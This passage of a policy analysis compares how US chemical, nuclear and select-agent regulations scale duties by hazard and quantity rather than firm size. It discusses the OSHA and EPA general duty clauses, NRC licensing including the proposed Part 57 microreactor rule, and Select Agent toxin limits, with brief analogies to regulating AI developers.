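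The general duty clause applies whatever quantity of a chemical a site holds. According to EHS Daily Advisor, some companies get into trouble because they assume that a site below the Risk Management Program (RMP) threshold has no obligations.

Unlike OSHA's clause, EPA's protects neighbors as well as workers, and it can apply to a business with no employees. It covers fewer hazards than OSHA's, because it concerns only releases of dangerous substances. Congress told EPA to apply its clause in the same manner and to the same extent as OSHA's, so decisions on OSHA's clause are a natural guide to both.

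### A warehouse below the threshold

The large food company's warehouse with 9,000 pounds of ammonia is outside PSM and RMP, but both general duties apply to it. Suppose its compressor room has no ammonia detector and the warehouse has no evacuation plan for a leak.

OSHA would probably have a good case. Workers enter the room, so a leak is a hazard to them. The refrigeration industry's safety standard calls for detectors in such rooms, which is evidence that the industry recognizes the danger. A high concentration of ammonia can kill, and the company could buy a detector and connect it to an alarm and a fan.

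EPA would consider risks beyond the room. It could ask whether the company had studied how ammonia might escape and where it would go, kept the pipes and valves in good repair, and arranged with the fire department to warn the neighbors. If the company had fallen short on any one of these, EPA could bring a case without waiting for a leak.

These duties are still lighter than PSM's, because the company would have to make the warehouse safe but could largely choose how. A family firm with 3,000 pounds of ammonia would have the same two duties, though it would probably need to do less to meet them if its system was simpler.

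### The 2002 study of reactive chemicals

Accidents with unlisted chemicals test how well the general duties cover hazards that the lists omit. The best evidence comes from the Chemical Safety Board's study of uncontrolled reactions, *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). The Board began it after a runaway reaction at a Morton International dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, injured nine workers in 1998. An explosion at the Napp Technologies plant in Lodi, New Jersey, had killed five workers in 1995.

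The Board's staff searched existing accident data to find the 167 incidents, which occurred from 1980 to 2001. They also visited plants, surveyed small, medium and large companies about how they managed reactive chemicals, and asked OSHA and EPA about their rules.

Of the 167 incidents, 48 were fatal and killed 108 people, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. Nearly 50 affected the public, according to ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. Chemical Safety Board*. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither rule covered. Other chemicals were on only one agency's list. For example, OSHA's list includes hydroxylamine, but EPA's rule did not cover it, according to CSB's *Incident Data* (2003). A 1999 hydroxylamine explosion at Concept Sciences, near Allentown, Pennsylvania, killed a member of the public and damaged nearby businesses.

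The 167 incidents were the ones the staff could find, not a random sample, so the true share involving unlisted chemicals could be higher or lower. Listing a chemical also didn't prevent every accident, since a little under half of the incidents involved chemicals that at least one rule covered.

OSHA's general duty applied to private employers for the whole period, and EPA's for about half of it. General duties alone therefore did not prevent a substantial number of serious accidents. The study can't show how many accidents they did prevent, because its data include only accidents that happened.

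The Board concluded that lists of chemicals were an inadequate way to regulate dangerous reactions. It asked OSHA and EPA to extend their specific rules instead of proposing to rely on the general duties, and it wanted OSHA to make companies evaluate possible dangerous reactions in every process under PSM, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Votes 5-0 to Recommend New OSHA, EPA*.

OSHA responded by doing more to make companies aware of the danger. The Board's chairman wrote back that this was not enough and that OSHA needed to revise the standard, as Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals* reports. More than twenty years later, J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a revision of PSM among OSHA's long-term actions, which the agency does not expect to act on within a year.

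### Is a general duty fair, and can anyone enforce it?

Critics object that a company can't easily tell what a general duty requires. In *Chemical Users*, the law firm Taft makes this point about EPA's clause, whose key term is undefined. A small firm can use a delivery note to check whether it reaches the ammonia threshold, but it may need a consultant to learn which precautions its industry expects.

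Industry codes partly answer this objection, because a firm can read the code for its trade and treat it as a minimum. OSHA also can't punish an employer for a danger that neither the employer nor its industry recognized. But relying on codes and industry recognition protects the public least when a hazard is new, because nobody has written a code yet. A general duty for AI developers would have the same problem.

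Using a company's own knowledge against it may also discourage candor. In a 2014 case about the marine park SeaWorld, the court relied partly on the company's own precautions around killer whales as evidence that it recognized the danger. A firm that hears of such a case might write less down, but that would be risky because OSHA can also use what the rest of the industry knows to prove that a hazard was recognized.

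Agencies can enforce the clauses before anyone gets hurt, contrary to another complaint about them. OSHA did so in American Smelting, relying on air tests, although National Realty and SeaWorld both followed a death. EPA can also inspect a site and demand information to check whether it complies, according to EPA's *General Duty Clause Enforcement Process and Authorities*. But neither clause requires a company to register or file a plan, so an agency may not notice a small site below the thresholds until something goes wrong. The Clean Air Act also bars private citizens from suing to enforce EPA's clause, so neighbors who suspect a danger have to persuade the agency to act.

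Each case also takes a lot of work. If a specific standard requires a guardrail, an inspector only has to show that the guardrail is missing, but under the general duty OSHA must prove all four elements. In 2025, when OSHA proposed to repeal its lighting standard for construction sites, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that general duty cases are harder to prove and use more of the agency's resources.

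OSHA's heat program gives some idea of how rarely inspections lead to a citation. With no federal heat standard in force, OSHA has to use the general duty clause. MANCOMM, citing an OSHA directive, counts about 7,000 heat inspections from April 2022 to December 2024 and 60 general duty citations:

60/7,000 = 0.9 percent

Many inspections may have found nothing serious, so this doesn't show that OSHA failed to prove the other cases. But inspectors also sent 1,392 letters warning employers about heat hazards, which suggests that they often found a problem and didn't issue a citation.

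The main advantage of a general duty is that a company can't escape it by rearranging its stock. If the family firm split its 11,000 pounds of ammonia between two systems, or switched to a dangerous chemical on neither list, it could fall outside PSM and RMP but would still owe both general duties. General duties are therefore useful for covering what thresholds miss, but they are a weak replacement for thresholds because they give small firms less guidance and require regulators to prove more.

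### OSHA's 2025 proposal to narrow its clause

In July 2025 OSHA proposed to limit how the general duty clause applies to work that is dangerous by nature. The proposal grew out of the SeaWorld case, in which OSHA had cited the company for exposing trainers to killer whales during shows. The court upheld the citation and agreed that SeaWorld had to keep trainers behind barriers or at a minimum distance. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented, arguing that Congress could not have meant the clause's "vague terms" to let OSHA remake sports and entertainment.

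In OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), the agency provisionally agreed with him. It also cited recent Supreme Court decisions that require clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political significance. An employer would not have to remove a hazard if three conditions held:

- The risky activity is integral to the essential function of a professional or performance-based occupation.
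- The employer can't eliminate the hazard without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity.
- The employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard in ways that leave the nature of the activity unchanged.

OSHA named six kinds of work as examples: live entertainment, animal handling, professional and extreme sports, motorsports and high-risk recreation, combat training, and dangerous journalism. It estimated that the exemption would affect about 514 employers, about 499 of them small. The total is largely a guess, since OSHA assumed that each affected employer had three workers in these activities. If each had only one, the total would be 1,541. The exemption would depend on the activity, not the employer's size, so a large sports league could use it too.

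The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* objects that the proposal would weaken the safety net for workers whose employers decide that a danger is unavoidable. JD Supra's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* replies that critics have misunderstood the proposal, because employers would still have to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. OSHA's notice contributes to this confusion, because its explanation and cost estimate describe only the first two of the three conditions in the proposed rule.

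The list of six is also open-ended. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* reports that the change could have major implications for emergency response. Road builders have asked OSHA to extend the exemption to highway work, where employers don't control the danger from reckless drivers, according to ARTBA's *OSHA Moves to Scale Back Regulations*. A chemical company would find the exemption harder to use, because it can usually make a tank safer without changing what the tank is for.

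Comments on the proposal closed on November 1, 2025, according to OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking*. J. J. Keller's July 2026 summary listed a public hearing on it for that August, but the schedule that OSHA's head set out on August 10 in *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules* (Keeling, 2026) did not include one. OSHA does not seem to have issued a final rule by October 2026, so the clause still applies to these occupations.

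## Nuclear licensing: duties set by isotope, activity and possible release

A company can install a tank of chlorine without first getting permission from OSHA or EPA, but it generally needs a license before it can acquire radioactive material. eCFR's *Part 30* prohibits making, acquiring, possessing, using or transferring byproduct material without a license unless an exemption applies. Byproduct material is mostly material that a reactor or particle accelerator has made radioactive, such as the cesium and cobalt in industrial gauges. NRC's *§ 40.3 License requirements* sets the same condition for source material, which is mainly unenriched uranium and thorium.

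"Person" here means almost anyone, including an individual, a partnership, a corporation, a university, a state or a foreign government. A self-employed technician needs a license just as an oil company does. In most states, a state agency issues the license under an agreement with the NRC.

The holder's duties depend on the isotope (the particular form of the element), its activity, and how easily it could escape or be stolen.

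### From exempt quantities to specific licenses

Anyone may hold a very small source without a license. The limit is 10 microcuries for cesium-137 and 1 microcurie for cobalt-60. A curie is the amount of material in which 37 billion atoms decay each second. The disks that schools use to test Geiger counters have a strength of about 10 microcuries. The limit applies to each source separately, so a school can own several, but it may not combine them to get more radiation than the exemption allows.

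The next step up is a general license. It takes effect by regulation, without an application, whereas a specific license is issued to a named person who has applied for one (Syfert, *10 C.F.R. § 30.31*). The general license for gauges and similar devices is open to companies, hospitals, universities, governments and individuals in business (eCFR). For example, a brewery can use it for a gauge that checks how full its cans are. The brewery must keep the label on the gauge, test it for leaks (usually every six months), report its loss, and transfer it only to someone authorized to receive it. If the gauge contains at least 10 millicuries of cesium-137 or 1 millicurie of cobalt-60, the brewery must also register it.

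The gauge's manufacturer needs a specific license and must show that people with no training in radiation protection can operate the device safely. Because the manufacturer has already done most of the safety work, a brewery that uses the gauge has light duties, whether it is a small firm or a multinational.

Most of the stronger radioactive sources require a specific license. The applicant must show that its equipment and facilities are adequate and that its staff have the training and experience to use the material safely. A small firm may find this harder, but it must meet the same standard. The only relief it gets is a reduced annual fee.

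For two common isotopes, the main steps are:

| Duty | Cesium-137 | Cobalt-60 |
|---|---|---|
| License needed for any source above | 10 microcuries | 1 microcurie |
| Registration of a generally licensed gauge from | 10 millicuries | 1 millicurie |
| Category 2 security from | 27 curies (1 TBq) | 8.1 curies (0.3 TBq) |
| Category 1 security from | 2,700 curies (100 TBq) | 810 curies (30 TBq) |
| Emergency plan, or proof that none is needed, above | 3,000 curies | 5,000 curies |

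### Emergency plans and the right to prove they are unnecessary

The emergency-plan quantities, in section 30.72, apply to material that could get into the air because it is unsealed, plated onto a surface, or sealed only in glass. An applicant that wants to hold more than the listed amount must either write an emergency plan or show that a release would give nobody off site a dose above 1 rem, or above 5 rem to the thyroid. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources.

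The threshold is therefore a presumption that a firm can overturn with evidence about its own site. PSM gives operators no such option. But a small firm may have to hire a consultant to calculate the dose, which could cost more than writing the plan.

The order of the steps varies by isotope. For cesium-137, the emergency-plan quantity is slightly above the Category 1 security threshold. For americium-241, it is only 2 curies, far below the 16.2-curie threshold for Category 2 security, because a little americium in the lungs does great harm. For iodine-131, it is 10 curies, because the NRC assumes that half of the iodine would escape in an accident, compared with 1 percent of the cesium. The security thresholds are meant to prevent someone from stealing the material and using it to hurt people, which is a different danger from a laboratory fire.

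### A Part 37 case

Suppose a company that calibrates radiation instruments keeps 0.5 TBq of cesium-137 and 0.2 TBq of cobalt-60 in one locked room. The Category 2 thresholds are 1 TBq and 0.3 TBq, according to NRC, and eCFR's *Appendix E to Part 20* has the same figures for the sources that the agency tracks nationally. Neither source reaches its threshold, but by the sum of fractions

0.5/1 + 0.2/0.3 = 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17

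which is more than 1, so the company owes Category 2 security. For Category 1 the sum is 0.5/100 + 0.2/30, or about 0.012, so the stricter duties don't apply.

Before a company lets an employee be alone with Category 2 sources, it must take the employee's fingerprints, get an FBI criminal history check, and decide whether the employee is trustworthy. It must also write a security plan, keep the sources in a zone where it can detect an intruder, check at least weekly that they are still there, and coordinate with the local police. A company with Category 1 sources must be able to immediately detect an attempt to remove one.

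The company can reduce these duties by separating the sources. Part 37 adds sources together only if a thief could reach them by breaking through a single barrier, so if the cobalt were behind its own secure door, the two sources would be counted separately. This is similar to the cold store splitting its ammonia between two systems, but separating the sources fits the rule's purpose more closely because it reduces what a thief could take in one break-in.

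Small firms often hold strong radioactive sources. A two-person company that checks pipeline welds may use a camera containing 100 curies of iridium-192, well above the Category 2 threshold of 21.6 curies, and so has to meet the security rules. A hotel chain with 20,000 employees doesn't have to meet them if its only radioactive material is the tritium that lights its exit signs, which it holds under a general license.

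Iridium-192 loses half its activity about every 74 days, so the camera's source would fall below the threshold after about five and a half months. The Part 37 duties would then lapse without any decision by the NRC. The company would probably replace the source before that, because a weak one takes longer to produce an image.

The NRC is revising this part of its rules too. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists planned revisions to Parts 30, 31 and 37 among the changes that a 2025 executive order requires.

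### Special nuclear material

Plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium are subject to stricter rules because they can sustain a chain reaction and, in some forms, be used in a weapon. The law calls them special nuclear material. The NRC sorts them into three categories by quantity and, for uranium, by enrichment (the share of the uranium that is uranium-235).

| | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-235, enriched to 10% but less than 20% | Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | Plutonium or uranium-233 |
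|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 5 kg or more | None | None | 2 kg or more |
| Category II | More than 1 kg | 10 kg or more | None | More than 0.5 kg |
| Category III | More than 15 g | More than 1 kg | 10 kg or more | More than 15 g |

Category I begins at what the regulations call a formula quantity of strategic special nuclear material. "Strategic" means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. The holder adds them together using

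grams counted = grams of U-235 + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

and has a formula quantity if the total is 5,000 or more. The weighting makes a gram of plutonium count as much as 2.5 grams of uranium-235. This closes the same gap as the sum of fractions.

Security requirements depend on the kind of material as well as the amount. Large power plants use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, so their fresh fuel never rises above Category III, however much they have. Many microreactor designs use fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, and 10 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form is Category II. A small company's small reactor could therefore need tighter security for its fresh fuel than a large power plant does.

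### Why every reactor needs a license

Reactors have no exempt quantity. The Atomic Energy Act requires a license for a "utilization facility", meaning equipment that can use special nuclear material in an amount significant for national security, or in a way that affects public health and safety. In 1956 the NRC's predecessor decided that this included almost any nuclear reactor, which it defined as a device, other than a weapon, that sustains a chain reaction.

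The NRC reconsidered whether the smallest reactors could be excluded from this definition and concluded that they could not in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), its proposal for a new set of rules called Part 57. A reactor has to meet only one of the two tests to fall under the definition, and in the agency's view every reactor meets both. Any reactor eligible for the new rules would contain more than a kilogram of uranium-235, an amount that already requires security. If an operator loses control of a chain reaction, radiation, temperature and pressure can rise very quickly, even in a small reactor.

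Some developers would prefer that certain small reactors not count as utilization facilities. A lawsuit has argued that federal regulators never properly considered the question, and Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* says the NRC's explanation makes this argument harder to sustain. The NRC also rejected a general license for whole reactors, which would have let owners run them under the same kind of license a brewery uses for a gauge, because the Act allows general licenses only for a reactor's important component parts. The agency instead proposed a general license for some early construction work.

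Whether a reactor needs an NRC license depends on its purpose. The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense can regulate noncommercial reactors, such as defense facilities and demonstration projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). A start-up that wants to sell electricity needs an NRC license, as a large utility does.

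### Research reactors and emergency planning zones

Every reactor needs a license, but the requirements vary widely. Research reactors range from a few watts to tens of megawatts, and many are on university campuses. Congress told the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation on them that protects safety and security and to allow widespread research. Those that produce more than 10 megawatts of heat count as testing facilities and face closer review, as do some smaller ones with riskier features, such as liquid fuel.

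Money does matter under the law in one respect. A reactor can't be licensed as a research reactor if too large a share of its annual cost goes toward producing things for sale. This test concerns the reactor's purpose, so a wealthy university can pass it as easily as a poor one.

Emergency planning also scales with the possible release. Around a large power plant, the authorities plan for evacuation or shelter within about 10 miles, and for contaminated food and water within about 50. The NRC can set zones case by case for reactors that produce less than 250 megawatts of heat. In 2023 it added an option for small modular reactors and other new designs, under which the inner zone covers only the area where someone could receive 1 rem in an accident, even if that area ends at the plant's fence. The Department of Energy supported the proposal, arguing that the public would be safe because the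 developer would calculate the zone from the doses its own design could cause.

The 10-mile distance is easy to check, but it is the same for very different reactors. The dose test is closer to the actual hazard, but it depends on an accurate calculation. Part 57 would rely on such calculations even more.

### Part 53 and the microreactor proposal

The NRC wrote its older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, with large water-cooled reactors in mind. Part 53, which took effect in April 2026, is a voluntary alternative for commercial reactors of any technology or size. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely various accidents are and how much harm each would do. It mostly supplements fixed requirements under the older rules, but Part 53 makes it central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and how to plan for emergencies and security, as the lawyer Tison Campbell explains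 in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

Part 57 would be narrower and faster. The NRC published the proposal in May 2026 for microreactors and other reactors "with comparable risk profiles". It chose not to define a microreactor by its power, because a design with better safety features might be able to run at higher power without being more dangerous. A reactor would instead have to pass two tests:

- In a severe postulated accident, a member of the public outside the site would receive no more than 1 rem, even without evacuating or taking shelter.
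- The reactor would contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium in total.

It would also need certain design features. For example, its power would have to fall by itself as its temperature rises, and it would have to stay cool after shutdown without powered pumps.

The developer could choose between two ways to calculate the dose. The simpler method assumes a severe release whether or not it is likely. The other considers only credible accidents and takes more analysis to justify. The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries because their developers chose different methods. Money therefore matters indirectly, since a developer that can afford the fuller analysis may be able to use a smaller site. But the simpler method gives a small company a more cautious result without weakening the safety limit.

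The fuel limit is a backstop for accidents worse than the ones the developer analyzes. To choose it, the NRC calculated how much fuel a range of designs would contain. Large water-cooled reactors had 71 to 154 metric tons at the start of a fuel cycle, and a large molten salt reactor had about 43. None of the others had more than 9.3. A limit of 15 or 20 metric tons would fit these data about as well as the chosen limit of 10, since all three fall in the wide gap between 9.3 and 43.

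Breakthrough broadly supports the proposal but has doubts about the limit on fuel weight. It says NuScale's power module and X-energy's Xe-100 would qualify, while GE Vernova's BWRX-300 and TerraPower's Natrium would not. Breakthrough asks why a larger reactor should face a more demanding process if the applicant can also show that nobody off site would receive more than 1 rem. The NRC has asked for comments on replacing the fuel limit with a test based on how fast the fuel would heat up. That test would follow the hazard more closely, but a weight limit is much easier to verify.

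The limit also applies to each reactor, not to the site. A company could put twelve reactors with 9 metric tons each on one site:

12 × 9 = 108 metric tons

That is more fuel than some large reactors contain. The reactors are separate machines, so one accident might release only a twelfth of it, but an earthquake or a fire could affect several at once. The proposal therefore requires the developer to set a limit on the number of reactors at the site and study whether work on one could endanger another.

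A reactor that qualified would get a much lighter process. The NRC expects it could issue an operating license within 6 to 12 months of accepting a good application, provided the developer builds on time and any hearing goes quickly. One application could cover a fleet of identical reactors. The operator would still need an emergency plan and arrangements with local responders, but no emergency planning zone. It could choose among recognized quality assurance programs, and the NRC doesn't expect to station a full-time inspector at the site. NRC official Jeremy Bowen compared the risk to that of today's research and test reactors, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*.

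The owner's size doesn't affect eligibility for Part 57. A utility with 20,000 employees could use it for a reactor containing 5 metric tons of fuel, if the design met the other tests, while a start-up with 30 employees would have to use one of the other routes for a reactor containing 12 metric tons. The start-up's reactor has more than twice as much fuel, though the start-up might well argue that it has more need of a cheaper process.

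### The dispute over Executive Order 14300

Part 57 is one of many changes that President Trump ordered in May 2025. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to revise nearly all its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The agency had nine months to propose the new rules and 18 to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*.

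Supporters say the old rules didn't account for how much less harm some designs can do. A developer of a small reactor had to follow procedures written for a plant with perhaps twenty times as much fuel, or ask for exemptions one at a time. Breakthrough argues that this adds cost and delay without improving safety, and can keep useful reactors from being built. The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save the industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. The savings also depend on how many companies apply, and would be much smaller if the expected boom in microreactors doesn't happen.

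The order goes well beyond low-risk designs, though. In July 2026 the NRC proposed revising its rules on siting, emergency preparedness and licensing, including those for large plants. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the revision would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The order also told the agency to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. The final version of Part 53 no longer uses that phrase, and the NRC said its general radiation standards were sufficient (Campbell). The argument that small reactors need lighter rules can't justify that change, because Part 53 is open to large reactors too.

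Critics worry mainly that the NRC will check less. In October 2026 it finished a rule that lets companies reuse test data from reactors authorized by the Energy and Defense Departments. The Heritage Foundation and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported the rule, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Skeptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies in Oregon and New York. Skeptics argued that some of the data might be classified, which could put it beyond independent civilian review, and that the departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still do its own review and added a statement that the safety standards do not change. Companies must also identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect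 safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

Whether the NRC can keep that promise depends partly on its staff, and it has been losing people faster than usual. The White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the most experienced people had left and that "interns and fellows" would replace them (FedScoop).

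Outside checks are also getting narrower. In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that limits its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to legally required reviews and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports. The committee's chairman has endorsed the change. Another November rule sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a license. But the NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), which should help local groups that can't afford a lawyer.

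Much of this disagreement is about verification. Someone can accept that a low-risk reactor deserves lighter rules and still doubt that the NRC will identify a reactor that isn't low-risk. Breakthrough itself wants the agency to explain what will replace resident inspectors and how an operator will show, year after year, that the reactor is still safe without human action. Rules based on calculated risk probably need better reviewers than fixed rules, because finding a bad assumption in an accident model takes more skill than measuring a 10-mile zone. Standard designs would reduce the work by letting the NRC review a design once and reuse the result, but an error in that review would then apply to every reactor built to the design.

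No operating record exists yet to settle the matter. The executive order set a deadline of November 23, 2026, for the final microreactor rule, and the NRC appears not to have issued it as of mid-November.

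## Dangerous pathogens and toxins: registration triggered by possession

A laboratory needs federal permission to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus, much as a company needs a license to buy a strong radioactive source. Congress set up this system in 2002, after someone killed five people and made 17 others ill by mailing anthrax spores. In *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2024), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the cost at $3 billion for decontaminating postal facilities and buying mail-sanitizing equipment after those attacks.

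CDC and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run the system together as the Federal Select Agent Program. A select agent is an organism on one of their lists. CDC's rules cover threats to people (42 CFR Part 73), and USDA's cover threats to animals (9 CFR Part 121) and plants (7 CFR Part 331). Some agents, including anthrax, threaten both people and livestock and appear on both agencies' lists, but a laboratory that works with them registers with only one agency.

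### How an agent gets onto the list

The 2002 law requires the health department, which includes CDC, to consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The department can add other criteria, such as the needs of children. USDA considers similar questions about animals, plants and the market for farm products. Since 2018, USDA has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hinder research on the disease, and whether the harm to research would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. None of these criteria concerns the size of the organization that holds the agent. Both departments must review their lists at least every two years.

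### Who must register

Part 73, reproduced in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), bars anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. The rule covers government agencies, universities, corporations and sole proprietors. A certificate lasts up to three years and covers specific agents and activities at one location.

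The applicant must appoint a responsible official, who has to be physically present at the site and make sure it follows the rules. The Attorney General then carries out security risk assessments, which are background checks on the organization, the responsible official, and anyone who owns at least half of the organization or manages its work with the agents. Anyone who will have access to an agent also needs a check. The government can, for example, refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of involvement with terrorists.

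The laboratory must also write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and practice them at least once a year. It has to train its staff, keep an inventory, and report any theft, loss or release immediately. CDC can inspect a laboratory before registering it and can return at any time without notice.

Suppose a start-up with 12 employees, a state university and a drug company with 20,000 employees all want to study the bacterium that causes Q fever. All three need a certificate, a responsible official, the same three plans and a background check on each scientist. The state university is exempt from the checks on the organization and its owners because it is a public institution. A private university isn't exempt, however small it is.

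Registration has no fee, so there is nothing to discount for small firms. It does take time. CDC estimates that the responsible official spends 12 hours a week on it for eight months, at $75.70 an hour:

12 hours × 32 weeks × $75.70 = about $29,000

This cost would be a much larger share of the start-up's budget than of the drug company's, and it doesn't include building a secure laboratory.

The main exemptions depend on what the holder is doing. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample doesn't have to register if it secures the agent, reports it, and destroys it or sends it to a registered laboratory, usually within seven days. A clinic can use an approved drug that contains botulinum toxin without registering, as long as it follows the drug laws.

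### Extra duties for Tier 1 agents

Some agents fall into Tier 1, which has stricter rules. An executive order reserves Tier 1 for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and have the most potential to cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Tier 1 includes the agents that cause anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox.

A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring them afterward. At least three physical barriers must protect the agent, and an alarm system must cover the area whenever it is unoccupied. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive. The laboratory must also have an occupational health program and hold annual briefings on insider threats. A laboratory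 with smallpox also needs a fourth barrier, security guards, and Top Secret clearance for anyone with unescorted access.

These duties depend on which agent the laboratory holds, whereas the NRC's security categories depend on how much radioactive material a company has. The duties could still be harder for some small firms to meet. A start-up far from a police station might have to pay for stronger barriers than a large university with its own campus police.

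### Why toxins have a threshold and organisms do not

Part 73 has no threshold quantity for listed organisms. It covers any living amount, because a laboratory could grow a tiny sample into a large stock. AI model weights are similar in that anyone with one copy can make more. A toxin doesn't multiply, so the amount on hand limits the harm it can do, as with a tank of chlorine.

A scientist can therefore hold a small amount of a listed toxin without registering. Federal Select Agent Program's *Permissible Toxin Amounts* includes these limits:

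| Toxin | Most that one investigator can hold without registering |
|---|---|
| Botulinum neurotoxins | 1 mg |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxins, subtypes A to E | 100 mg |
| Conotoxins of the listed type, from cone snails | 200 mg |
| Ricin | 1,000 mg |

Older tables still in circulation can be wrong. For example, those from before 2025 give 100 mg for conotoxins.

The limit applies to the total that a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, controls at any time. A university with five investigators who each control 800 mg of ricin would have 4,000 mg but wouldn't have to register, while a start-up whose only investigator controls 1,100 mg would. The NRC, by contrast, would add up all the radioactive sources that a thief could reach through a single barrier, whoever was using them. Under Part 73, the total depends on who controls the toxin, which is simple to check but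 can treat a large institution more lightly than a small one. For a commercial manufacturer or distributor, the rule counts the company's whole stock, however it is divided among its scientists.

Part 73 also doesn't use a sum of fractions. An investigator with 600 mg of ricin and 600 mg of abrin, a similar plant toxin with the same limit, is below both limits, although

600/1,000 + 600/1,000 = 1.2

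Laboratories below the limits still have some duties, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* (2016). Before transferring any amount of a listed toxin, the sender must use due diligence to identify the recipient and establish that they have a legitimate need for it, such as research. The sender must record the recipient's name and contact details, the amount and the stated purpose, and report anything suspicious to CDC. CDC can inspect these records without notice. These duties make it harder for someone to build up a dangerous stock through small orders.

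Larger transfers, and all transfers of listed organisms, normally need advance approval from CDC or USDA, and the recipient must be registered. The recipient must alert the agency if a package is more than 48 hours late.

In 2024, CDC proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1 while keeping the toxin there, because the organism itself doesn't normally cause disease. Nine of the 14 comments supported the change, but CDC dropped it after others objected that laboratories would struggle to apply different rules to bacteria and toxin that they often handle in the same experiment. CDC also noted that the bacteria can make the toxin. A laboratory with no toxin today could produce some later, so a rule that covered only the toxin would miss part of the danger.

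### The changes of January 2025

The latest changes to the list took effect on January 16, 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, *2025 SA Grams*, 2025). The agencies removed five agents, moved one into Tier 1 and raised the limit for one toxin.

Three of the five were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause brucellosis in livestock and sometimes in people. CDC reasoned that the disease kills few people, rarely spreads between them and responds to antibiotics. Only USDA had listed the other two. One was a mildew that can survive and reproduce only in its host plant, according to Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024). The other was African horse sickness virus, which spreads through biting insects. A commenter objected that such insects live in the United States, where no vaccine is available. USDA replied that vaccines exist abroad and that it considered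 whether anyone was likely to use the virus as a weapon, not just whether it was deadly.

CDC moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 because it spreads between people, kills an estimated 40 to 100 percent of those it infects, and can leave survivors with lasting neurological damage. Nine of the ten comments opposed the move, and eight of those said CDC had not justified singling out Nipah from other pathogens in the same risk group. CDC expected little extra cost, because all eight laboratories registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents.

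The agency raised the conotoxin limit from 100 to 200 mg after comparing conotoxins with other toxins with much higher limits. It relied partly on the Department of Homeland Security's models of possible attacks. Only four registered laboratories were working with conotoxins, but the higher limit could let other laboratories study larger amounts without registering.

Both agencies concluded that the changes would not significantly burden small entities. They are probably right, since most of the changes removed duties, but their figures are hard to trust. CDC put the share of small firms in the affected industries at less than 4 percent, while USDA put it at about 32 percent. USDA's figure treats all 28,291 veterinary firms in its data as large, although it defined a small one as having receipts of $10 million or less. Most veterinary practices earn far less than that. If USDA had counted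 them all as small, the share would have been

(16,149 + 28,291)/50,281 = 88 percent

Even a correct figure would describe whole industries, not the 236 organizations registered with the program. Those organizations included 84 academic institutions and 42 commercial ones, but neither agency counted how many were small.

More changes may follow. The agencies also proposed new biosafety and security rules in 2024 and were still working on them when they finished the list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). As of August 18, 2026, the health department had not amended Part 73 again (eCFR).

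### Does the list miss new threats?

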